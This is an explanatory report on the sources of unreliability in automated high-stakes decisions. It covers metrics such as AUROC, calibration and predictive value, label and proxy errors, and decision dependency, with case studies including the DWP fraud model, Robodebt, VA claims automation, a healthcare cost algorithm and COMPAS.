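# Sources of unreliability in AI outputs used for high-stakes automated decisions

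## What makes an AI output reliable enough to decide on?

Automated decision-making means letting software decide something about a person or supply most of the grounds for someone else's decision. Hospitals use it to identify patients who may be getting worse, benefit agencies to choose which claims to check, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. Self-driving cars do it many times a second. Over 60% of the US population lives in a jurisdiction that uses risk assessment tools in pretrial release decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, income, family or safety. An output is whatever the software contributes to the decision, such as a score, a label, a recommendation, a summary or a turn of the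 wheel.

The law often defines automated decision-making more narrowly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, uses the term only for significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, draft guidance, 2026). The wider meaning is more useful for judging reliability, because a wrong score can still cause harm when an official relies on it.

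"Reliable" also has a narrow technical sense. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) defines reliability as the repeatability and stability of an output across users, occasions and conditions, and validity as how closely a model reflects what its designer meant to measure. Anyone about to act on an output needs both, because a reliable output can still be invalid, like the reading from a bathroom scale that is three kilos too heavy every morning.

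### One case from record to appeal

Suppose someone in the UK makes a new claim for Universal Credit, a state benefit, and asks for an advance to cover bills until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to check such requests for fraud. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the tool, describes most of the steps in handling a request.

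An AI output's reliability depends first on the records behind it. The model receives data from a new claim and is trained on past claims to predict their recorded outcomes, called labels. The data can be wrong because the new claim contains a mistake or because the label captures the wrong thing. For example, DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if an official then refused payment, which makes refusal a proxy for fraud. If officials have refused honest people, a model trained on those refusals will learn to flag more people like them.

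Next the model estimates the probability that the claim is fraudulent. It bases this estimate on patterns in its training data, so it can be unreliable for unfamiliar cases. The mix of claimants or the methods of fraudsters may have changed since training, which statisticians call distribution shift, or a claim may lie outside the range of the training data, so that the model has to extrapolate. The model returns a probability in either case. Claimants aged 66 and over are rare in this system, making up about 0.1% of the requests that DWP analysed. The model referred them 49 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were less than a quarter as likely to be correct. The department warns that the group is too small for firm conclusions and does not say that rarity caused the gap, but this is the pattern one would expect if it had.

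A score has no effect until somebody attaches an action to it, and this is where errors of use enter. The legal magazine Counsel describes a system that flags claimants whose scores exceed a threshold, after which staff review them. A fraud score might be good enough for choosing whom to ask for another document but far too weak for refusing money. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

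A DWP employee then looks at all the available information and approves or declines the advance. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that a model sent the case, and the department mixes in control cases that the model did not consider risky. This is a sensible defence against automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Oversight can still fail through haste or missing information. Most low-scoring requests also go through without anyone checking them for fraud, so the department has to send a random sample of them to officials to find out how much the model misses.

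The claimant can appeal against a refusal in the ordinary way or ask again. But appeals tend to expose only wrongful refusals, because a person wrongly paid has no reason to complain. This gap is more dangerous in a hospital, where a patient whom an alarm failed to flag may never learn that there was an alarm.

The outcome of this case may then join the records developers use to train the next version. Liu and colleagues' diagram of the system includes a database of past decisions and outcomes that feeds each new model, so a reviewer's mistake this year can become an error in later training data.

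### Rules, trained models and language models

The fraud model is a trained predictive model. Agencies also make decisions using much simpler software and, increasingly, language models, which fail in different ways.

In a system of hand-written rules, people spell out every condition and the computer applies them, for example by suspending a payment if recorded savings exceed a set limit. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only executes human-written rules from the EU's legal definition of AI. Such a rule cannot pick up a bad pattern from training data, because it has none, and a claimant's lawyer can read it. It goes wrong when the record it uses is wrong, or when its author did not foresee a case. Rules are often the real alternative to a model. Liu and colleagues note that without a score,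 an organisation would typically rank people by categories of eligibility. They cite research on housing vouchers which found that those categories reflected a loose mix of aims, some of them in competition.

To train a predictive model, developers supply past cases paired with labels, and a fitting procedure estimates how to predict the labels from the cases. The simplest common version is logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a person by a weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Random forests and neural networks can fit far more complicated relationships. The Commission's guidelines leave some uses of logistic regression outside the definition of AI, but that distinction helps little in judging reliability, because a logistic regression trained on a bad label is as misleading as a neural network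 trained on the same one.

A language model learns from very large amounts of text by predicting the next word or fragment of a word, and it can then follow instructions in ordinary language. The same model can give a probability, recommend an action or write a summary. The UK Home Office has used one to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials who decide the claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in which specialists read every summary before a decision-maker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Officials with summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and a sample of decisions showed no change in quality. According to the campaign group Open Rights Group, which published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the department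 was using this tool and a companion search tool in every asylum decision by October 2026.

Errors in a summary are harder to count than errors in a score. The error may be a missing sentence, and the pilot summaries gave no transcript references for readers to check. A summary also has no threshold to adjust. Somebody has to build a test for the particular task, as the Home Office did with its specialists.

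### How to measure a score

Performance measures are well established for outputs that sort people into likely and unlikely cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through 32 of them using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model was applied to 894 women whose data had not been used to build it. Testing a model on new people or in new places is called external validation.

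The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1; ADNEX scored 0.91. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91. The probabilities would then be too low to justify the more thorough surgery, even for women at extreme risk.

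Calibration measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 people it gives a 20% risk will turn out to have the condition. ADNEX ranked patients well, but its probabilities were too low. There were 23% more malignant tumours among these women than its probabilities added up to.

The remaining measures need a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of false cases that it does not flag. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours, a sensitivity of 95%, and left 296 of the 460 benign ones unflagged, a specificity of 64%. Both measures group cases by their true status, which nobody knows when the decision is made. An official or doctor who sees a flag needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are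 true. For ADNEX it was 414 out of 578, or 72%.

That figure is due in large part to almost half the women having cancer. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, by contrast, only 3% have a condition, and a model detects it with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
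| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The model catches 240 of the 300 true cases. It also raises 970 false alarms, because 10% of a very large healthy group is a lot of people. Only 240 of the 1,210 alarms are right, about one in five. Written as a formula, with *p* for the share of people who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

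Put the same model to work where 30% of people have the condition and the value rises to 77%. Sensitivity and specificity need not move at all. As *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) points out, sensitivity depends only on the true cases and specificity only on the false ones, so changing the ratio between the two groups, and nothing else, leaves both as they were. (In practice something else often does change, such as how ill the patients are.)

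Accuracy, the share of people the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide when a condition is this rare. The model's accuracy here is 89.7%, while a program that never flagged anyone would reach 97%. Although only one in five of the model's alarms is right, a flagged person is more than six times as likely to have the condition as someone picked at random, and fewer than 1 in 100 unflagged people have it. A flag may therefore be an excellent reason for a second look.

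Relative figures need the same care. DWP found its model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraudulent requests as a random sample. That means about 3 in every 100 flags are correct if 1% of requests are fraudulent, and 58 in every 100 if 20% are.

### From a good average to a single person

All these measures are averages over a group, so they can hide differences between smaller groups within it. The DWP model referred people aged 55 to 65 for checks 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but each referral was only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. An official who knew only the overall hit rate would trust a flag on a 60-year-old too much. The department has said it will retrain the model to reduce such gaps.

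Finer groups do not get rid of the problem. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) examined how much one patient's estimated risk depends on how the model was developed, again using ovarian tumours. They combined 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining or handling the data and 3 hospitals as the source of training patients. For each of the 594 combinations, they trained models on 100 different random samples, then used all 59,400 models to estimate the risk of cancer for the same 100 women.

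The models were very good by the usual standard, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. Yet the middle 95% of their estimates for the same woman spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for one woman they spanned 0.99. With a 10% threshold for recommending surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority's recommendation.

Those figures come from training samples of 10,000 patients, but more data barely helped, since disagreement was 12% with samples of 400. The larger samples did reduce disagreement between models built to the same recipe, from 6% to 1%. An ordinary confidence interval covers only this second kind of variation, so a narrow interval around a patient's score can give a false sense of security. The large training sets were synthetic, generated from the records of about 1,000 real patients. According to the paper, its results probably understate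 the spread, because all the models used the same six facts about each patient.

Even the best possible model would leave some uncertainty. Two patients can match on every input it uses and still have different outcomes, so a patient with a correctly estimated risk of 20% still cannot know whether the event will happen to her.

Barreñada and colleagues still argue that such a model is worth using if following it leaves patients better off on the whole, provided that doctors treat its score as one input to a conversation with the patient. I find this persuasive when the doctor and patient can discuss the score and order another test, but much less so when the score alone determines the decision and the person affected cannot challenge it.

 

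The same ranking can also lead to very different decisions. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave several language models 576 written cases, 64 of them emergencies, and asked separately for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. Every model's probabilities separated emergencies from non-emergencies very well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. But when the models were not told which mistake was worse, they recommended hospital for anywhere from 12% to 28% of the non-emergencies. In an earlier study of the same cases, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that reportedly ran on one of the models tested, sent only about 10% of the non-emergencies to hospital and caught only 48% of the emergencies. Yamin and colleagues attributed most, but not all, of that shortfall to an unstated preference for avoiding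 needless visits, since the underlying model's probabilities should have allowed the service to catch more emergencies at the same rate of false alarms.

For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful", and that even good discrimination and calibration together do not show that anyone should use it. Whether an output is reliable enough depends on how it is used. An alarm that is right one time in five can justify sending a nurse to the bedside, but not stopping a family's income. A new hospital, a different threshold or a more hurried reviewer can also make the same score unsafe to act on, even if the model stays the same.

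## What goes wrong when the data are wrong or record the wrong thing?

Data can cause errors in automated decisions in several ways. The inputs may be wrong or missing when the software handles a case. The record of a claimant's savings may be out of date, or nobody may have recorded that she is disabled. The labels used to train the model may be wrong, for example because a clerk marked honest claims as fraud. Or every label may be correct but record something other than what the decision is about. The UK benefits model, for instance, uses refused payments as a proxy for fraud.

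Wrong inputs, wrong labels and proxies need different repairs. Correcting an input can fix one person's decision the same day. A wrong label harms people whose own records are correct, because the model applies to them what it learned from others. A proxy is even harder to notice, because anyone who checks the labels against the files will find that they match.

### Robodebt: the right total in the wrong fortnights

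Australia's Robodebt scheme failed because of its input data. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme used hand-written rules, not AI. It compared the earnings people reported while on benefits with the pay their employers declared to the tax office. If someone did not respond to a query about a mismatch, or could not explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights under review. Officials called this step averaging, and barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog, quotes the Royal Commission's description of it.

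Someone might spend 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings, then find a job and earn A$26,000 over the other 13. Her employer would declare one total for the year.

| | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work | Year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 | A$26,000 |
| What averaging assigned per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

She truthfully told the benefits agency that she was earning nothing. Averaging assigns her A$13,000 of income during the months when she had none, so the system calculates that she was overpaid. The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. As an invented example, suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. An averaged income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce the benefit by A$400, so over 13 fortnights the system would calculate a debt of A$5,200, although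 she owes nothing.

The employer's figure was correct, but robodebt mistakenly used a yearly total as a proxy for fortnightly income. This works for anyone who earns the same amount all year, but people who claim benefits are unusually likely to have started or stopped work partway through. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, singled out students in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he had warned about averaging in 2017 and remembered thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

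Robodebt also removed the step that used to catch such errors, in which compliance officers examined the file and could ask employers for information. Recipients instead had to disprove the figure or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty, according to report text quoted by Self-Employed Australia. One casual worker told a parliamentary committee that they had to guess their future earnings, on official instructions, and then received a huge debt that their payslips did not change. barnoldlaw (2022) quotes this evidence and the court order that undid the scheme's legal basis, which said that averaged income alone cannot establish that a debt exists. According to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and cut all the averaged debts to zero in 2020.

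### Automated claims in the United States

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the families of veterans who die of an illness or injury caused by their service. Its software scans documents such as death certificates, extracts data and applies rules that staff wrote. If a claim satisfies every rule, the software can grant it and issue the letter without human involvement. Any claim it cannot grant goes to an employee, so the software never refuses one itself.

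The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 decisions or letters from one year contained a legal or procedural defect. But many of the defects were in the explanation, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence, and in most cases the evidence did support paying the family. At least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. In some of those cases the software had not verified that the claimant was eligible, or had granted the benefit with no medical evidence linking the death to military service.

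The defective letters still matter because many left out findings in the family's favour, which the law requires VA to include and which bind later decision-makers. A faulty rule also produces the same error whenever the same facts come up. The inspectors briefed VA on their preliminary findings in March 2025, then reviewed 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

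VA's quality checks were poorly suited to finding these errors. The checklist for automated claims mainly asked whether the software had extracted the data properly and followed its rules, so a decision that followed a bad rule could pass. VA agreed to the recommendation on checklists but objected to any suggestion that automated and manual claims need identical ones. It accepted another recommendation only in part, complaining that the inspectors had treated high blood pressure claims as more prone to error. The inspectors replied that they had not concluded this and had sampled more of those claims to test an early suspicion.

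For disability claims by living veterans, VA uses a different tool, Automated Decision Support, which gathers evidence for an employee who makes the decision. In 2023 the inspector general examined software of this kind that summarised records for high blood pressure claims. Of the first 30 summary sheets sampled, 37% were deficient, and of the next 30, 57% were. Staff then made wrong decisions on more than a quarter of the 60 claims, according to *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023). The samples are small, but the result is worrying because each sheet carried a warning that the system did not check every source of medical information (VA Office of Inspector General, *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project*, 2023).

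More complaints came from VA employees, who told Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, that an automated tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits, though they did not give an error rate. VA officials say that AI will not replace the people who process claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Paul Shute, VA's former director of benefits automation, told The War Horse that Automated Decision Support does not make the final decision on a veteran's rating. He also said that gathering and understanding the evidence had taken up about 86% of the time a claim was pending, which explains why VA wanted the tool.

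The errors that inspectors have documented so far are mostly evidence about rules and record-keeping rather than AI. The survivors' system makes its decisions with hand-written rules. A 2024 presentation on the website of SOCOM, the US military's special operations command, describes Automated Decision Support as retrieving, extracting and indexing data, which software can do with or without a trained model. GovCIO Media & Research's *VBA Uses Automation to Tackle Claims Surge, Augment Workforce* reports that the office that runs Automated Decision Support plans to expand its use of AI. The clearest AI case is a model that screens for fraudulent changes to veterans' bank details and refers them to investigators. Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, describes that model to Congress and notes that VA is exploring generative AI for sorting claims and making preliminary decisions. Generative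 AI may avoid some of the rigidity of hand-written rules, but inspectors can read a faulty rule, and Thomas warns that generative AI's opacity could make errors harder to detect.

A single missing fact can reverse a decision. Michigan uses Bridges, a system run by the consulting firm Deloitte, to determine who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Marie Noon, a former bank manager with a rare form of arthritis, was eligible through a programme for disabled adults who work. Bridges did not register that she was disabled and treated her as earning too much, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* (2026). She paid hundreds of dollars for medicines and cut back on visits to her doctor. The state reversed the decision after months of pushback, as Pradhan, Liss and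 Wells (2026) report in *'I just wanted to give up'*.

Michigan's health department says it is "not aware of any widespread or systemic issues" with disability-based eligibility in Bridges. Deloitte says that it found no anomalies causing routine denials of disabled people, and that states own the systems and set their specifications. Neither reply rules out the error in Noon's case, and the dispute is over how many other cases there are. KFF Health News relied on court documents, emails and interviews, which can establish that a fault exists but not how often it occurs. Upturn (2024) had already reported similar problems in Michigan and Tennessee to the Federal Trade Commission. Checking a random sample of denials against medical evidence of disability would largely settle the dispute. The fault is an ordinary IT error that could occur without AI.

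### Label errors that blur and label errors that steer

A trained model can go wrong even when a person's own record is perfect, because somebody else's labels were not. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a simple description of the problem from survey research:

recorded label = true value + error

The effect of errors in the data depends on what the errors have in common. A hospital might want to predict pain on a scale from 0 to 100 using nurses' records that typically miss the true value by 10 points, too high as often as too low. The error in an average of *n* independent records is then about 10/√*n*, which is 1 point with 100 records and 0.1 with 10,000. Errors of this kind obscure the pattern, but collecting more data reduces their effect.

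Now suppose the records also understate one group's pain by 5 points. The average for that group will be about 5 points too low, give or take 1 with 100 records and 0.1 with 10,000. The extra data only make the hospital more confident in the wrong answer, and the model will direct pain relief away from those patients.

Yes-or-no labels are slightly less forgiving. Let *p* be the true probability that a person has a condition. If clerks miss a share *a* of the true cases and wrongly mark a share *b* of the false ones, a well-trained model will learn the probability of the *record*:

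*q* = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p*

If the error rates *a* and *b* are both 10%, someone whose true risk is 2% gets a score of 11.6%, and someone whose true risk is 90% gets 82%. The scores stay in the right order as long as the two error rates are the same for everyone and add up to less than 1. More data will therefore repair the ranking, and with it the AUROC, but the probabilities will stay too close together no matter how much data is added. A developer has to know the error rates to correct the probabilities.

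If the error rates differ between groups, even the model's ranking of cases becomes unreliable. Suppose 20% of people in each of two towns have a disease, but doctors record 90% of the cases in one town and 45% in the other. The labels will show rates of 18% and 9%. An agency that sends help wherever the model predicts a rate above 12% could help the first town and not the second, although the need is the same.

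In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared wrong labels with the more familiar problem of too few records from a group. They altered the training data in seven datasets, covering subjects from credit to chest X-rays. In some runs they deleted some or all of a disadvantaged group's records. In others they kept the records but changed the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and they varied how easily a model could infer group membership from the other data. Then they tested the models on unaltered data. Missing records led to less discrimination than researchers usually suppose. Wrong labels could do far more damage when the model could infer who belonged to the group.

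This is good evidence that collecting more records from a neglected group can be the wrong fix. It probably does not settle how the two faults compare outside the laboratory, where nobody controls how many labels are wrong. The test data also kept any errors they already had. For example, one dataset's labels recorded only the reoffending that the justice system knew about.

### Medical spending as a proxy for medical need

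The best-known study of a bad proxy is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2019). It examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as additional nursing and easier access to appointments. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance data, excluding race, to predict how much their care would cost the following year. The assumption was that expensive patients are the ones who need help.

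The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare the scores with health as well as cost.

The algorithm predicted cost well, in that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, they had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. They were also sicker by other measures, including laboratory results, blood pressure and diabetes control.

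This happened because care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers pointed to poorer access to care and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. Patients who got less care cost less, so the algorithm gave them lower scores, which made them less likely to get more care. When the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

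The researchers also tested different labels by training three models on the same patients and the same kinds of input. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions.

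The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer combined health with cost in the label, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

That second, much larger dataset makes it hard to dismiss the result as a quirk of one hospital. The replacement label is still a proxy, because a chronic condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. A person who rarely sees a doctor may therefore look healthier than she is. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the study understated the gap. Hospitals face a similarly difficult choice of label when they decide which recorded event counts as sepsis for an alarm.

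Predicting cost makes sense for an insurer that needs to set next year's budget. But the problem appeared when health systems used the forecast to distribute care, and no test of how accurately it predicted cost could have revealed the problem.

### Rearrest as a proxy for reoffending

COMPAS, a commercial tool, gives US defendants a risk score from 1 to 10, which judges use when deciding on bail and sometimes on sentences. Judges want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, especially a violent one. There is no complete record of who commits crimes, so developers use arrests as a substitute.

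Leaving wrongful arrests aside, the relationship is simple:

chance of arrest = chance of offending × chance that an offence leads to arrest

Two people may each have a 30% chance of offending. If police make an arrest for 40% of offences in one neighbourhood and 20% in the other, the chances of arrest are 12% and 6%. A model can predict both figures perfectly and still make one person look twice as dangerous as the other. (Police often decide where to patrol on the basis of past arrests, which is one way in which earlier decisions shape the record.)

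Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite evidence that such differences follow race. In the US, Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. They also cite research showing that Black and White people are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but that police arrest Black people for possession at about twice the rate. Drugs are the easiest case to check because surveys ask people about their drug use, while the evidence on violent crime is less direct.

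This bias can change which facts a model should use. If two defendants have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes. Knowing the neighbourhood helps a model predict the next arrest, but it pushes the estimate of future offending in the wrong direction. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai take this example from research by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, who conclude that the model would do better without the neighbourhood.

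Their own analysis begins with COMPAS records that ProPublica published. Using three methods of comparing people who were alike in other recorded respects, they found that Black defendants received risk scores 12% to 19% higher. They then trained a logistic regression on the records, because COMPAS's workings are a trade secret. On a scale where 1 means both groups get the same treatment, the original data scored 0.48 and the new model's predictions scored 0.38. They conclude that common models amplify the bias in their data.

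This part of the evidence is narrower than the conclusion. In the test as described, the labels were COMPAS's own high and low scores. The test therefore shows a model exaggerating an inequality in the scores it learned to copy, but does not directly measure what happens to the bias in arrests.

The paper's larger argument is about whether fairness rules make models less accurate. Critics of these rules, including Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, say that Black defendants receive high scores more often partly because they have more prior arrests, which do help predict reoffending. On this view, forcing a model to treat groups more equally would make it less accurate and lead to the release of more people who go on to commit crimes. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted a model until it classified people as high-risk at nearly equal rates across groups, its accuracy against the outcome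 recorded in the data fell by 31% for Black defendants and by 4.5% for everyone else.

They reply that this accuracy is the wrong thing to protect. COMPAS may be perfectly fair as a forecast of rearrest but unfair as a forecast of reoffending, so a model that gets worse at predicting rearrest need not get worse at predicting reoffending. That seems right, and it is an important correction for anyone who reads a loss of accuracy as a count of extra crimes.

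Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further, however, and argue that someone who accepts that the scores are biased should expect the adjustment to cause no loss in predicting actual reoffending. This is true only if the adjustment removes about as much bias as the arrests introduced. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, the true risks were both 30%, so equal scores would be correct. If the true risks were 30% and 20%, equal scores would overcorrect. They also note that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. Their paper shows that rearrest figures cannot tell us how much accuracy is lost by adjusting the scores, but it does not show that the loss is zero.

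Adding more defendants to the data would not help, because their records would have the same kind of label. Counting only arrests for violent offences might help, because that label is closer to what a judge wants to know and excludes arrests for drug possession. But such arrests are relatively rare, so the model would have fewer examples of them to learn from.

### Checking and correcting a label

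The most direct remedy is to find out the truth for a sample of people and compare it with the label. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had blood tests and diagnoses, which measured health independently of spending. A benefits agency could ask experienced investigators to re-examine a random sample of past claims, both paid and refused, without telling them the original decision. The comparison needs to be done separately for each group, because a label that is fairly accurate on average can be much less accurate for some people than for others.

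Measuring how often a label misses true cases also requires a large sample. If investigators examine 100 true cases of fraud and find that the label missed 20, the 20% miss rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. A miss rate of 30% among 100 cases from another group would not reliably show that the groups differ. If fraud is rare, finding 100 true cases could mean reviewing several thousand claims.

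Once the error rates are known, a developer can reverse the earlier formula:

*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

If clerks mislabel 10% of true cases and 10% of false ones, a score of 11.6% converts back to the true risk of 2%. But if the developer believes that clerks mislabel only 5% of the false cases, the corrected risk comes out at 7.8%, almost four times too high. When a condition is rare, a small mistake in the assumed mislabeling rate can produce an error larger than the true risk.

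When people label data by judgement, a measurement model can help find the sources of error. Chew and colleagues divide the error into the difficulty of the case, the lasting habits of the person labelling it, and passing causes such as tiredness, and they found evidence of all three in a dataset of judgements about language. An agency can begin to separate these sources by giving the same cases to several officials and giving some officials the same case twice. If an official's answer to the same case changes from week to week, averaging more labels will reduce the noise. If she is always harsher than her colleagues, the agency can adjust for it or retrain her. The method cannot easily expose an error that all the officials share. For example, if they all distrust the same kind of honest claimant, their labels will agree and so appear reliable.

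Sometimes nobody can establish the truth for even a small sample. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for such cases, using reports of losses from natural disasters. Some US counties record damage more thoroughly than others, so the reported losses mix real damage with differences in reporting. A model estimates how severe each event was from other measurements, such as sensor readings, that respond to the damage but not to the reporting. The method then compares places that suffered similar events and treats the remaining gap in their reported losses as reporting bias.

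The method recovered the bias well in artificial data, where the researchers had introduced it themselves, but the real disaster records had no true figure to compare with the result. The method depends on the assumption that the extra measurements are free of the bias, and data alone may not reveal whether they are. Criminal justice has few measurements that might qualify, because convictions and most other court records depend on arrests. Surveys of drug use come closer, which makes them useful for exposing bias in drug arrests, but an anonymous survey cannot correct the label of a particular defendant.

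Developers can also ask whether the available data are good enough before they start building. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, reviewed 774 examples of AI and found that harm often arises when a task requires better performance than the data can support. In their example, moderately accurate speech recognition is fine for a voicemail but not for a trial transcript. By that standard, a health system has reasonable options because it can choose a label closer to need and check it against medical tests. A court that wants to predict violence has much less suitable data. If it uses a model trained on arrests anyway, it should at least present the score to the judge as a forecast of arrest.

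## Why can a model predict the record well and still mislead the decision?

A label can accurately record the right outcome and still mislead because earlier decisions helped to produce that outcome. Child-welfare agencies in the US take more than 4 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and a call worker must decide whether to open an investigation. The worker needs to know what is likely to happen to the child if the agency does nothing, but the agency has recorded what happened to past children after it investigated and helped some of their families. This problem is called decision dependency.

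### Risk with help and risk without it

Suppose 100 families look identical in an agency's records.

| | Families | Bad outcomes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got services | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Got no services | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 26 | 26% |

A model trained on all 100 families will give the next such family a score of 26%. If the agency investigates only families that score above 30%, it will screen this one out. But the family's risk without services is 50%, assuming the families that received services and those that didn't were alike to begin with. The score is fairly low because the agency used to help most of these families, and using it this way would end that help.

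In symbols, *X* stands for the recorded facts about a family, *Y* for the recorded outcome and *Y*(0) for the outcome the family would have without intervention. The decision needs *E*[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without intervention for families with those facts. A model fitted to the record learns *E*[*Y* | *X*], which mixes families who got help with families who did not:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%

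The recorded rate depends on how many families the agency helped. If it had helped only 20 of the 100, the rate would have been 42% and the next family would have been investigated. Old records can also make a model overestimate a defendant's risk, as in the "zombie predictions" that Liu and colleagues describe, where the model was trained on data from before reforms made rearrest less likely.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) describe two corrections and find that language models often omit both unless the prompt explains the problem. The simpler correction trains only on untreated cases, which here gives 20 bad outcomes in 40, or 50%. The other gives treated cases no weight and weights each untreated case by one divided by its chance of being untreated. That chance is 40% here, so each untreated family counts as 2.5 families, and the 20 bad outcomes become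 50 in 100. The two answers match because these families all look the same. In real data, the kinds of family that usually get help are scarce among the untreated, and the weights restore them to their proper share. This can help when data are limited or the model is too simple to fit every kind of family.

### When the corrections fail

Both corrections assume that the data contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability, and it often fails. A social worker may act on something a caller said, or a doctor on a test result that has just come in. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Ground(less) Truth* that a model may not have access to either.

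Suppose the call workers sensed which families were in the worst trouble and helped them, and 70% of those families would have had a bad outcome without services. The true rate for all 100 families is then 62%, so the corrected model's 50% is too low. If the workers instead helped families who were coping better, with a true risk of 30%, the records would look exactly the same, but the true rate would be 38% and the model's 50% would be too high.

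Ignorability is more plausible when researchers have everything the decision-maker saw. In four Utah counties, judges made the first bail decision from a file, with no hearing. For *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) obtained those files, which include the police officers' sworn accounts of the arrests and are more complete than most agencies' records.

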